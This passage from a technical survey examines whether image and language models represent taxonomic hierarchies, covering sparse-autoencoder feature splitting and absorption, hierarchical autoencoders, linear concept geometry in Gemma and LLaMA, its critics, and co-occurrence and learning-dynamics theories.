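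Learned features can distinguish whales from sharks without grouping whales with other mammals. The clearest evidence of that grouping would be a feature that is active for whales, dogs and monkeys but not for fish. A feature for the narrowest group containing dogs and primates would have to cover about 200 classes. The animal groups that Olson and colleagues name are much smaller, with two classes of whale and five of sharks and rays.

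Olson and colleagues' results show weaker agreement with the hierarchy in the early layers, though they state the opposite in their first paper's discussion, probably by mistake. The weak early results apply only to the class token, which starts out the same for every photograph. The vectors for individual image patches could contain animal groups much earlier.

### Maps and neighbor lists

Research on language models has paid more attention to where the features lie. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer language model. They plotted the 512 features of one SAE and the 4,096 of another on one UMAP map, so readers could see which narrow features lay around a broad one.

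By 2024, researchers were making such maps for much larger models and listing each feature's nearest neighbors by cosine similarity. These lists avoid UMAP's distortions because they measure similarity in the original space. The neighbors of a Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, included features for other places in San Francisco. A taxonomy would put the bridge closest to other suspension bridges, wherever they are. Such a list therefore shows that features are related in some way, but not that they represent the same kind of thing.

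#### Features that occur together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether features that are active in the same passages also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, and recorded which of about 16,000 SAE features were active in each block of 256 tokens. Their best measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

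$$\phi=\frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, $m_{00}$ is the number in which neither is, and the other two terms count the blocks in which only one is. Suppose that out of 1,000 blocks, a dog feature is active in 50, a leash feature in 20, and both in 15. Their coefficient is 0.46. If a monkey feature is also active in 20 blocks but shares only 2 of them with the dog feature, their coefficient is 0.03, so this measure places the dog feature closer to the leash feature than to the monkey feature.

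Li and colleagues clustered the features once by co-occurrence and once by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The two clusterings agreed 954 standard deviations more than expected by chance. A classifier could also predict a feature's co-occurrence cluster from its direction, scoring 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relation is.

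The clusters were also very broad. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English cluster split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. These are types of document, so we can't learn much from them about whether animals form a group within English, let alone whether mammals do.

Li and colleagues also looked for finer patterns among the directions, such as the parallelogram that four words would form if the step from "man" to "woman" were the same as the step from "king" to "queen." Their first search among SAE features found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own activation vectors for known word pairs and found that irrelevant properties, such as word length, distorted the parallelograms. Removing these properties made the shapes much clearer. But the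 removal method used the known relations between the words, so the result doesn't show that an unguided search would find them.

#### Is a list of features enough?

The superposition hypothesis, the usual basis for SAEs, is that a network makes room for its many features by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, it doesn't matter which direction a feature gets. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this leaves out important information. For example, some language models place the days of the week on a circle in the correct order. A list of seven weekday features wouldn't reveal that order, even with a perfect description of each.

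The article also cites the orderly UMAP maps of features and the way broad features divide into narrower ones in larger SAEs, which suggests a tree. The weekday circle is stronger evidence because its order is easy to check, whereas the maps and the tree could partly reflect the SAE's training. Apollo Research makes the related point that sentences about blue boats will lie near other sentences about boats and near other sentences about blue things in any sensible space, so finding those clusters doesn't reveal how the space itself is organized. Even if the positions of features carry information, that information may not be a hierarchy, since the weekdays form a circle rather than a tree.

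### Feature splitting and absorption

When an SAE has room for more features, it often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Suppose a layer represents terriers as (1, 0.3) and spaniels as (1, −0.3). A small SAE might have one dog feature with direction (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.09 for each breed. A larger SAE can have a separate feature for each breed, which removes the error while still using one active feature per photograph.

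The terrier and spaniel directions have a cosine similarity of 0.83, so they appear close together on a map or in a neighbor list. The dog feature has disappeared, although the network hasn't changed. A missing group feature is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the group, and the number of group features researchers find depends on the SAE's size.

Feature absorption can happen even when the broad feature remains. Suppose a network represents a dog as $a+d$ and a monkey as $a+m$, where $a$ stands for "animal" and the three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The most natural dictionary has one feature for each vector, and a photograph of a dog activates both "animal" and "dog." But since a dog is always an animal, the SAE can move a share $\delta$ of the animal component into the dog direction, which becomes $d+\delta a$, rescaled to length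 1. It still rebuilds the dog perfectly if the animal feature's strength falls to $1-\delta$ and the dog feature's rises to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of these strengths:

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This sum falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so training favors absorption. If the same thing happens to the monkey feature, the results are:

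| | No absorption ($\delta=0$) | Half ($\delta=0.5$) | Full ($\delta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| strength of "animal" for a dog | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| strength of "dog" for a dog | 1 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| sum of strengths | 2 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| error in rebuilding the dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cosine of dog and monkey directions | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With full absorption, the animal feature is inactive for dogs and monkeys and active only for animals without a feature of their own. Someone who inspected its strongest examples would see only animals and might not notice that dogs and monkeys are missing. Their absence would lower the feature's ontological coverage. ImageNet has 398 animal classes, so an animal feature that was inactive for the 118 dogs would have a coverage of 0.70. The seven-species bird feature at layer 24 may have gaps for the same reason, but testing that would require checking which features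 are active for the other 52 birds.

Absorption also changes the similarity between decoder directions. The cosine between the dog and monkey activation vectors is 0.5 in every column of the table, because the network is the same. The SAE either separates the shared animal component or leaves it in both directions. If the network also had a mammal component, full absorption would give the dog and monkey decoder directions a cosine of 0.67, but dog and trout only 0.41. These directions would match the taxonomy, but they would add nothing to what the class means already show. Without absorption, all these features would be at right angles, but that wouldn't mean the network represents dogs and monkeys as unrelated.

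Splitting may help explain why two studies seem to disagree. Li and colleagues found a clear relation between how often two features were active together and how similar their directions were. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2's vectors for image patches and whole images. Many of the decoder directions were more closely aligned than random ones would be, but how often two features were active together explained only 8% of the variation in the similarity of their directions (a correlation of 0.28).

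The studies count co-occurrence on very different scales. A single image patch seldom shows both a terrier and a spaniel, so their features can have similar directions yet almost never be active together. A 256-token passage about a dog show can activate both. Fel and colleagues add that even the weak correlation they found might result from how such methods reconstruct activations.

They also found pairs of features with related meanings but nearly opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts. Cosine similarity ranks these pairs as the least similar of all, so a feature's neighbor list would leave out its opposite.

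### Autoencoders built to be hierarchical

Researchers have designed SAEs that discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, arranges its features in nested groups and trains each group to rebuild the activation vector without the features outside it. In simplified form, its error term is

$$\sum_{m}\Big\|x-\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i d_i\Big\|^2$$

where the outer sum runs over a few chosen group sizes, such as the first 100 features, the first 1,000 and all of them. Suppose the smallest group contains "animal" but not "dog." For the dog vector $a+d$, an animal feature with full strength leaves a squared error of 1 in that group. If the animal feature is silent because the dog feature has absorbed it, the error is 2. The training therefore rewards the SAE for keeping the animal feature active for dogs.

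A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which broad feature a narrow one belongs to. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built those links into the network. Each of their top-level features has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 child features, which can be active only if the parent is. The SAE rebuilds an activation vector as

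$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j\in K}\left(z_j d_j+\Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\text{SAE}_j\!\left(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}x\right)\right)$$

where $K$ is the set of active parents, $z_j$ and $d_j$ are a parent's strength and direction, and the two matrices $\Pi_j$ translate between the full space and a small space of four or eight dimensions that belongs to that parent. At most one child per parent can be active. This reflects the idea that a corgi is a dog plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

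Muchane and colleagues trained it on a billion activation vectors that Gemma 2-2B produced from Wikipedia articles. It rebuilt activations more accurately than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level features. In a test based on the first letters of words, it also showed less absorption, and absorption increased more slowly as the SAE grew. Its features for the same sentence in English and French overlapped more. Of the eight strongest features in English and the eight in French, an average of 8.4 appeared in only one list, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE.

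These improvements are only indirect evidence of a hierarchy in the model. The child features give the SAE extra capacity, which would probably improve its accuracy even if they were largely unrelated to their parents. The parent–child links also exist before training begins. Like agglomerative clustering, the method returns a hierarchy for any data, so finding one isn't evidence that the model had it.

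The design requires only that a child feature never be active without its parent, and many relations besides "is a kind of" can satisfy that. In a small test on Gemma's output vectors for single words, a parent for US states had a child for Midwestern states, which fits a taxonomy. The larger SAEs also linked a parent for marriage to a child for divorce, and a parent for the San Francisco Bay Area to a child for Stanford, though neither child is a kind of its parent.

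The training also affects the distances between parent features. To discourage duplicates, Muchane and colleagues added a penalty that pushes each parent's decoder direction toward a right angle with the other parents' encoder weights. If "dog" and "primate" were both parents, this penalty would tend to separate them, so the distance between them would be poor evidence of how the model relates dogs to primates.

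To test the links fairly, researchers could randomly reassign the children to parents, retrain only the strengths, and check how much the accuracy falls. They could also train the same SAE on artificial vectors without a hierarchy and count how many plausible-looking families it produces.

### Different runs and untrained networks

An SAE begins training with random weights, and another run on the same activations can find different features. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this by matching each of the $c$ features in one run with a different feature in another so that the average cosine was as high as possible:

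$$\text{stability}=\max_{P}\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\!\left(d_i,d'_{P(i)}\right)$$

Over five runs with 4,096 features each, the score was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets of directions. The score was about 0.92 for the 512 features that contributed most to rebuilding the activations. These accounted for 99% of the total feature strength, so the unstable features contributed very little.

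The Papadimitriou team found that rare, specific features were the most likely to change. In most image collections, "dog" is common and "Samoyed" is rare, so a single SAE is probably more reliable for coarse structure than for fine structure. ImageNet, which has 118 dog classes, could be an exception. Olson and colleagues trained only one SAE per layer, so it isn't known whether the features for whales or for sharks and rays would reappear in another run.

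Sensible-looking features don't by themselves show that a network has learned anything. Muchane and colleagues avoided general automated scores of interpretability for this reason, citing research by Heap and colleagues (2025) on SAEs for randomly initialized language models. Untrained image encoders also agree with WordNet better than chance when researchers compare group averages, so an SAE for an untrained DINOv2 might find some features for visually similar classes. The random vectors that Olson and colleagues used control only for the choice of directions. Controlling for what training added would require an untrained network.

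### Concepts as regions

Some researchers now doubt that a concept such as "animal" is a single direction at all. Fel and colleagues proposed an alternative after studying their 32,000 DINOv2 features, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It treats an activation vector as a sum of several mixtures:

$$x=\sum_{g}\sum_{i}w_{gi}\,a_{gi},\qquad w_{gi}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_{gi}=1\ \text{for each }g$$

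Each group $g$ has its own landmarks $a_{gi}$, and the weights $w_{gi}$ place the input among them. A patch might be a rabbit among animals, brown among colors and fluffy among textures. "Animal" is the region spanned by all the animal landmarks. Fel and colleagues present this mechanism as a hypothesis, but it is plausible because each attention head in a transformer computes a weighted average of vectors and the network adds their results.

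If they are right, a hierarchy would naturally appear as containment, with the region for dogs inside the region for mammals, and the region for mammals inside the region for animals. The cosine between two decoder directions can't test this because it doesn't measure the size or shape of a region. Two groups could have similar central directions and still overlap very little.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes how ordinary SAEs divide up such regions. In experiments with artificial shapes, an SAE could give every spot on a curved surface its own feature or cover the whole surface with a few shared features. In real networks, the researchers found an intermediate pattern, in which each feature covered part of a surface and the parts overlapped. On a curve for temperature, for example, a feature for cold weather was active at one end and a feature for extreme heat at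 the other. A feature for seven birds could similarly be one fragment of a region for all birds, in which case researchers would need to examine all the fragments together to find the group.

Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, instead grouped the directions into blocks of up to 16 that switch on and off together, so each concept is a small subspace. They estimated how many dimensions a block used by its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared spreads along all its dimensions divided by the largest squared spread. For example, squared spreads of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 2. For 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, most stable ranks were between two and four.

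This suggests that a single direction is too simple for many visual concepts. But the method searches for subspaces, just as a standard SAE searches for lines, and a block with 16 available dimensions is unlikely to use exactly one. Fel and colleagues say the figure isn't final. The extra dimensions also don't necessarily separate kinds of animal. In a video of a wolf, positions within the blocks followed the tail, ears, face and legs.

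## Hierarchy in the geometry of language models

Researchers using sparse autoencoders find features first and then check whether any stand for groups of animals. Another approach is to start from a taxonomy and work out which vector each category should have. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for the last step of a language model, the choice of the next token.

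### Concepts as vectors

By the last step, the model has turned the text so far into a single vector $\lambda(x)$. It also has a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$, called an unembedding vector, for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. The dot products between them set the probabilities:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}$$

Park and colleagues say that a vector represents "animal" if adding it to $\lambda(x)$ makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else, such as whether the text continues in English or French, or the odds of "dog" against "sparrow." Every animal word must have the same dot product with the vector, because otherwise adding it would favor some animals over others. All other words must share a lower value, which becomes zero with the right choice of origin. The definition doesn't fix the vector's length, so they choose the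 length that makes the dot product with each animal word equal to the vector's squared length.

The angles between such vectors have no fixed meaning yet. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix, and every $\lambda(x)$ by the inverse of its transpose, leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can turn a right angle into almost any other. Park and colleagues use the version of the space in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, are at right angles. They call the dot product in that space the causal inner product. To estimate it, they whiten the unembedding vectors:

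$$g(y)=\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y)-\mathbb{E}[\gamma]\right)$$

This subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

Hierarchy enters through lists of words. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. The difference between the mammal vector and the animal vector stands for being a mammal rather than some other kind of animal. Adding the animal vector must not change those odds, so the two are at right angles:

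$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

The mammal vector is thus the animal vector plus a perpendicular component, and the dog vector is the mammal vector plus a further component. By the same reasoning, the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors.

A toy version with three numbers per word satisfies all these conditions:

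| Word | Vector | Dot product with animal (1, 0, 0) | With mammal (1, 1, 0) | With bird (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| monkey | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| sparrow | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to $\lambda(x)$ raises the scores of the dog, the monkey and the sparrow by 1 each. Each becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the oak, while the odds among the three stay the same. The mammal vector minus the animal vector is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to (1, 0, 0).

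The last part of the argument concerns sets of exclusive categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. If a model can give them any combination of probabilities, their vectors must form a simplex, which for four categories is a triangular pyramid. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, for example, moving along it to make fish more likely would also change the odds of mammal against bird. The corners of the simplex need not be equally far apart, as they are in neural collapse, so mammals could still lie closer to birds than to fish.

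#### Sister groups need not be close

Park and colleagues also expect the mammal and bird vectors to be similar, because both contain the animal vector. But in the toy version their dot product is 0. The shared animal vector contributes 1, and the parts that separate mammals from birds contribute −1 because they point in opposite directions.

In a whitened space, the dot product of two concept vectors equals the covariance, over the whole vocabulary, of each word's dot products with the two vectors. For perfect concept vectors of two categories with no words in common, this is slightly negative, as it is for two groups of classes in a fully collapsed space. If each category makes up 1% of the vocabulary, the cosine is about −0.01. Mammals would be no closer to birds than to an equally large category of kitchenware. The theorem therefore covers the inclusion of mammals in animals but doesn't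 explain why related groups would be neighbors, so closeness between mammals and birds in a real model would be a separate finding.

### Tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They used every WordNet category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms separately. This gave them 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the category's words have nearly equal values, well separated from those of other words.

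Park and colleagues first checked whether such vectors exist. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. Each word's score was the dot product of its unembedding vector with the category vector, divided by the category vector's squared length, so that a word that fit the category perfectly would score 1 and a word entirely outside it would score 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. So the vectors reflect something the words have in common. But the test is probably easier than it seems, because "dog" can be in the training set while "dogs" is in the test set, and two forms of one word are likely to have similar vectors.

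Next they added the vector for a broad distinction and calculated how the log odds between pairs of words changed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all the pairs:

| Vector added | Change for that distinction | Narrower distinction | Change for that one |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
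| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

In the first row, the odds of an animal word against a plant word rise about 170-fold, while the odds of a reptile against a mammal hardly change on average. The standard deviation for reptiles against mammals is 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs still shift by a factor of two or three, some up and some down. The change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two word vectors. It doesn't depend on any text, so the table describes the geometry of the words and not how the model behaves when it writes.

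The result most relevant to the question about dogs and primates comes from comparing WordNet distances with the cosines between all the category vectors. Parent and child categories had similar vectors, and so did sister groups. Shuffling left parents and children similar, because their word lists overlap, but made sister groups nearly perpendicular. The nearness of sister groups therefore comes from Gemma's vectors, not from the method.

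Finally, they measured the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. It was close to 0, as the theorem requires, but only with the causal inner product. Without whitening, the vectors were no longer at right angles. LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, gave similar results for nouns.

These tests don't cover dogs and primates directly. The animal part of the hierarchy had 15 categories, including carnivores, ungulates and two kinds of bird, but not primates, probably because too few of their names are single tokens. The method works only with single-token words and only in the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) gets past both limits by mapping a concept's vector in an earlier layer to its parent category's vector in a later one. This mapping also works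 for names of more than one token, such as Babe Ruth, whose parent category is baseball player.

### The objection that random words pass the same tests

In the first version, from June 2024, Park and colleagues tested only Gemma and didn't include shuffled controls. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces." They ran the original code on words for different emotions and on five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones.

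The emotion words, the nonsense categories and the untrained vectors all produced plots like those for animals. Words for joy clustered around zero along the sadness direction, although one might expect negative values there because joy and sadness are opposites. The nonsense categories showed the same right angles and formed the corners of a simplex. Real animal categories also did so when represented by untrained vectors.

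#### Why right angles are so common

Golechha and colleagues explain this by the number of dimensions. Take two random vectors of length 1 in $n$ dimensions. Their dot product is the sum of $n$ small products, each with an average of 0 and a variance of about $1/n^2$, so the variance of the sum is $1/n$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2048}}\approx 0.022$$

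which is an angle within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle.

Whitening makes a trained model's vocabulary vary equally in all $n$ directions. The word vectors then have an average squared length of $n$, and the average squared dot product between two of them is also $n$. If their lengths are about equal, the typical cosine is $\sqrt{n}/n=1/\sqrt{n}$, the same as for random vectors, whatever the model has learned. With at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the words perpendicular, apart from a small effect of subtracting the mean. Gemma has far more words than dimensions, so its words can only be nearly perpendicular on average.

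The simplex is just as easy to obtain. Four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on a common plane, so almost any four categories form a simplex, in this case a triangular pyramid.

However, whitening doesn't prevent related words from being close, because the limit applies to the average pair and related words are a small minority of all pairs. A word in Gemma's vocabulary could have a cosine of 0.5 with 100 related words, and they would account for only about a fifth of its total squared cosine.

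Dimension alone also can't explain why the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent. If the child and parent vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between their difference and the parent would be −0.71. This is why the cosines were far from 0 when Park and colleagues paired each category with a random parent.

The missing part of the explanation is that a child's words are also its parent's words. Suppose a parent category has $N$ words, $m$ of which belong to the child, and all the word vectors have length $r$ and are at right angles. Let $v_p$ and $v_c$ be the average vectors of the two categories. Then

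$$v_c\cdot v_p=\frac{m\,r^2}{mN}=\frac{r^2}{N}=v_p\cdot v_p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad (v_c-v_p)\cdot v_p=0$$

The calculation works for any words. For example, the list "dog, sandwich, running" meets the condition perfectly when placed inside the list "dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond". Park and colleagues give this example and much the same derivation in the later version of their paper, after finding that shuffled vectors also passed the test.

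#### Park's reply

In an online reply about the emotion plots, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines but pointed out that the plots didn't use a vector for joy. When Park estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the same word lists, the cosine between the two vectors was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. The correction seems fair, because opposites usually share most of their meaning. Joy and sadness are both emotions, so a taxonomy would place them fairly close together.

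Park and colleagues also repeated their test using 70% of the words in each category, selected independently, so the child's list was no longer contained in the parent's. With shuffled vectors, the cosine fell to around −0.2. The calculation above gives a similar value, −0.24, if the child has half as many words as the parent. With Gemma's real vectors, the cosine stayed close to 0, presumably because the words left out resemble the ones that remain.

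The objection therefore undermines the plots, the simplex, and the right angles measured with complete word lists, because these results fit nonsense as well as they fit a taxonomy. But the objection doesn't explain three results that shuffled vectors failed to reproduce: the scores of the held-out words, the similar vectors of sister groups, and the right angles that remain when the lists no longer nest.

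Even these results don't show that Gemma represents "is a kind of" differently from other relations. The test with incomplete lists seems to require only that each list contain related words. A list of leashes, collars and kennels might well pass if it were part of a longer list of words about dogs. Comparing such lists with taxonomic ones of the same size would be a better control than shuffling.

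### Word co-occurrence as a source of hierarchy

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what a concept vector should do. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar geometry from how often words appear near each other. Their theory is for word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one vector per word from the words around it. Up to an approximation, its vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

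$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}$$

where $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other. If two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, $M_{ij}$ is 0. If they do so three times as often, it is 1.

To measure how this number relates to the taxonomy, they counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance in WordNet, from zero to six links. On average, words that were closer in WordNet appeared together more often. The averages followed an exponential curve:

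$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

On this curve, words one link apart appear together about 80% more often than chance. The excess is 18% at two links, 5% at three and 1.4% at four.

#### The organism tree

Nava and Wyart illustrate the consequences with seven words. "Organism" branches into "plant" and "animal," "plant" into "flower" and "tree," and "animal" into "bird" and "fish." If $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between two words in this tree, the matrix has a simple set of eigenvectors. Each one gives every word a positive, negative or zero value, and its eigenvalue measures how much the word vectors vary along that pattern. For the fitted curve, the leading eigenvalues are:

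| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| all seven words on the same side | 3.47 |
| plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| flower against tree | 1.80 |
| bird against fish | 1.80 |

The remaining three eigenvalues are 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, for patterns that contrast different levels of the tree.

The contrast between "flower" and "tree" has eigenvalue $f(0)-f(2)=1.80$, where $f(0)$ is each word's value with itself and $f(2)$ is its value with the other. The two words are equally far from every other word, so all other contributions cancel. The contrast between plants and animals has a larger eigenvalue, mainly because it adds the contributions of the many close pairs among "plant," "flower" and "tree," and among the three animal words. Distant words contribute little. For example, "bird" and "flower" are four links apart and appear together almost exactly as often as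 chance predicts.

Nava and Wyart prove that this holds for every perfect binary tree whenever $f$ is positive and strictly decreasing. In such a tree, each branching point has two branches and all branches have the same depth. Swapping the two branches below any point leaves all the distances unchanged, so the eigenvectors fall into separate families. In one family, each eigenvector is constant across each level of the tree. In every other family, the eigenvectors contrast the two branches below one point and are zero elsewhere.

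The order from broad to fine follows from the matrices for these contrasts. The matrix for a shorter subtree appears unchanged in the corner of the matrix for a taller one. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as that of any such corner block, so the main contrast at a higher branching point has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the main contrast at any lower one. The result extends to trees with three or more branches at every point, but only approximately to irregular trees such as WordNet.

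#### Results for word2vec and Gemma

The organism tree matched the theory in both word2vec and Gemma 2B. In both models, the first pattern put all the words on the same side, the second separated plants from animals, and later ones made finer splits. Nava and Wyart chose this tree because it is easy to interpret, so it is weaker evidence than the tests on many other trees.

They started those tests with 11,735 nouns, after removing words without a clear main meaning and those that aren't single tokens in Gemma. From WordNet's hierarchy of these nouns they sampled perfect binary trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each starting word. For each tree they compared the leading $k$ eigenvectors from the theory, $V_k$, with those from the real vectors, $U_k$:

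$$g(k)=\frac1k\left\|U_k^\top V_k\right\|_F^2$$

The score $g(k)$ is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and averages $k/15$ for a random subspace. Comparing subspaces is necessary because patterns with equal eigenvalues, such as flower against tree and bird against fish, can be replaced by mixtures of each other. To summarize each tree in one number, they added up the amounts by which $g(k)$ exceeded $k/15$. Perfect agreement would give 7, and random vectors would give about 0.

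Both word2vec and Gemma aligned with the theory substantially better than shuffled words did, for trees of organisms, cognition words and the other starting words. The conclusions for Gemma were similar with and without whitening, the step that makes most words perpendicular. The broad-to-fine pattern therefore doesn't depend on whitening, so the objection of Golechha and colleagues does little to weaken this result.

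The order applies only within a selected tree. Across Gemma's full vocabulary, whitening gives every direction the same variance, so even a broad division cannot dominate. This may be why the result is compatible with the finding that differences between broad categories account for only a small share of the variation in language models' activations. The result also contrasts with the weak coarse structure of several image classifiers, although comparing a model with people's odd-one-out choices is a very different test from comparing it with WordNet.

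Nava and Wyart also built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test, again selecting 70% of the words for each category. The difference between the child and parent vectors was nearly perpendicular to the parent vector, as in Gemma, while with random parents, the cosines were far from 0. They conclude that the right angles can arise from pairwise word statistics and need no mechanism specific to hierarchy.

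That conclusion is sound but limited, because the curve takes WordNet distances as its input, so the artificial vectors already contain the tree. The evidence that real text is arranged this way is the measured fall in co-occurrence, which is an average over thousands of pairs. Individual pairs, such as "dog" and "leash", can depart from it. The theory treats these departures as noise, and the predicted patterns hold only if the noise is small.

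Gemma also differs from word2vec in that it predicts each token from a long context, and Nava and Wyart don't derive how its training would produce these vectors. Their experiments show the same pattern in both models, which makes a shared origin plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Broad distinctions first

An older theory derives a similar order in a different way. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) studied networks that learn which properties belong to which items. They removed the networks' nonlinear steps, which let them solve the course of learning exactly.

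Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The table of items and properties breaks down into four patterns, and a singular value measures the strength of each:

| Pattern | Singular value | Approximate learning time, relative to the finest distinctions |
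|---|---|---|
| what all four share | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| animals against plants | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| canary against salmon | 1 | 1 |
| oak against rose | 1 | 1 |

The time the network takes to learn each pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's singular value, so the network distinguishes animals from plants before it distinguishes a canary from a salmon. Each pattern also appears fairly suddenly after a period of little change, which resembles the stages in which children learn such categories.

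In both theories, a broad distinction is strong because many items support it. But Saxe and colleagues predict when a network will learn each distinction, while Nava and Wyart predict how much each contributes to the finished word vectors. The source of the hierarchy also differs. In Saxe and colleagues' earlier theory, the training targets specify which properties the items have. Word2vec receives only running text, so Nava and Wyart had to show that the pattern is present in the text.

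ResNet-50 learned to separate animals from artifacts long before it reached similar accuracy on random groups, which agrees with Saxe and colleagues' prediction. The match is loose, though, because ImageNet's labels list no shared properties and ResNet-50 is not a linear network.

### Does a statistical origin make the hierarchy less real?

Nava and Wyart write that the organization of word vectors may be useful for function but "is not driven by it." If the distances between a model's vectors follow a taxonomy, they do so whether the cause is word co-occurrence, training on captions or something else, so a statistical origin is no reason to dismiss the hierarchy. People also learn many categories from regularities in what they see and hear, and Saxe and colleagues developed their theory partly to explain how children do this. Dismissing a hierarchy because it was learned from statistics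 would mean dismissing much of human knowledge too.

The hierarchy's origin affects how far one can generalize from it. If it comes from co-occurrence, it should be reliable only where related things appear together in text. Whales probably appear near sharks and ships more often than near hippopotamuses. A model that relied on co-occurrence alone would then place whales among sea creatures, much as an image network might because of the blue water. Researchers could select pairs for which WordNet and co-occurrence counts differ and check which of the two a model's distances match more closely. Randomly sampled trees can't separate the two explanations, because WordNet and co-occurrence counts agree on average.

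Co-occurrence is also symmetric. "Dog" appears near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" appears near "dog," so no single entry in the matrix $M$ shows which word is broader. The whole pattern may help show this, since a word in the middle of a tree has more close neighbors than one at the end of a branch. The category vectors of Park and colleagues do distinguish parent from child, because the child's word list lies inside the parent's. But the researchers took those lists from WordNet, so the distinction was part of the method before they looked at the model.

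## Having a hierarchy in the space and using it

The distances between a model's vectors can follow a taxonomy without affecting its answers. Each layer multiplies the vectors it receives by its own weights, which can cancel directions that contribute a lot to the distances and amplify directions that contribute very little. This may be one reason why trees extracted from class distances classify photographs so much worse than the models they come from. To find out whether a model uses a hierarchy, researchers have to look at what it does:

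| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
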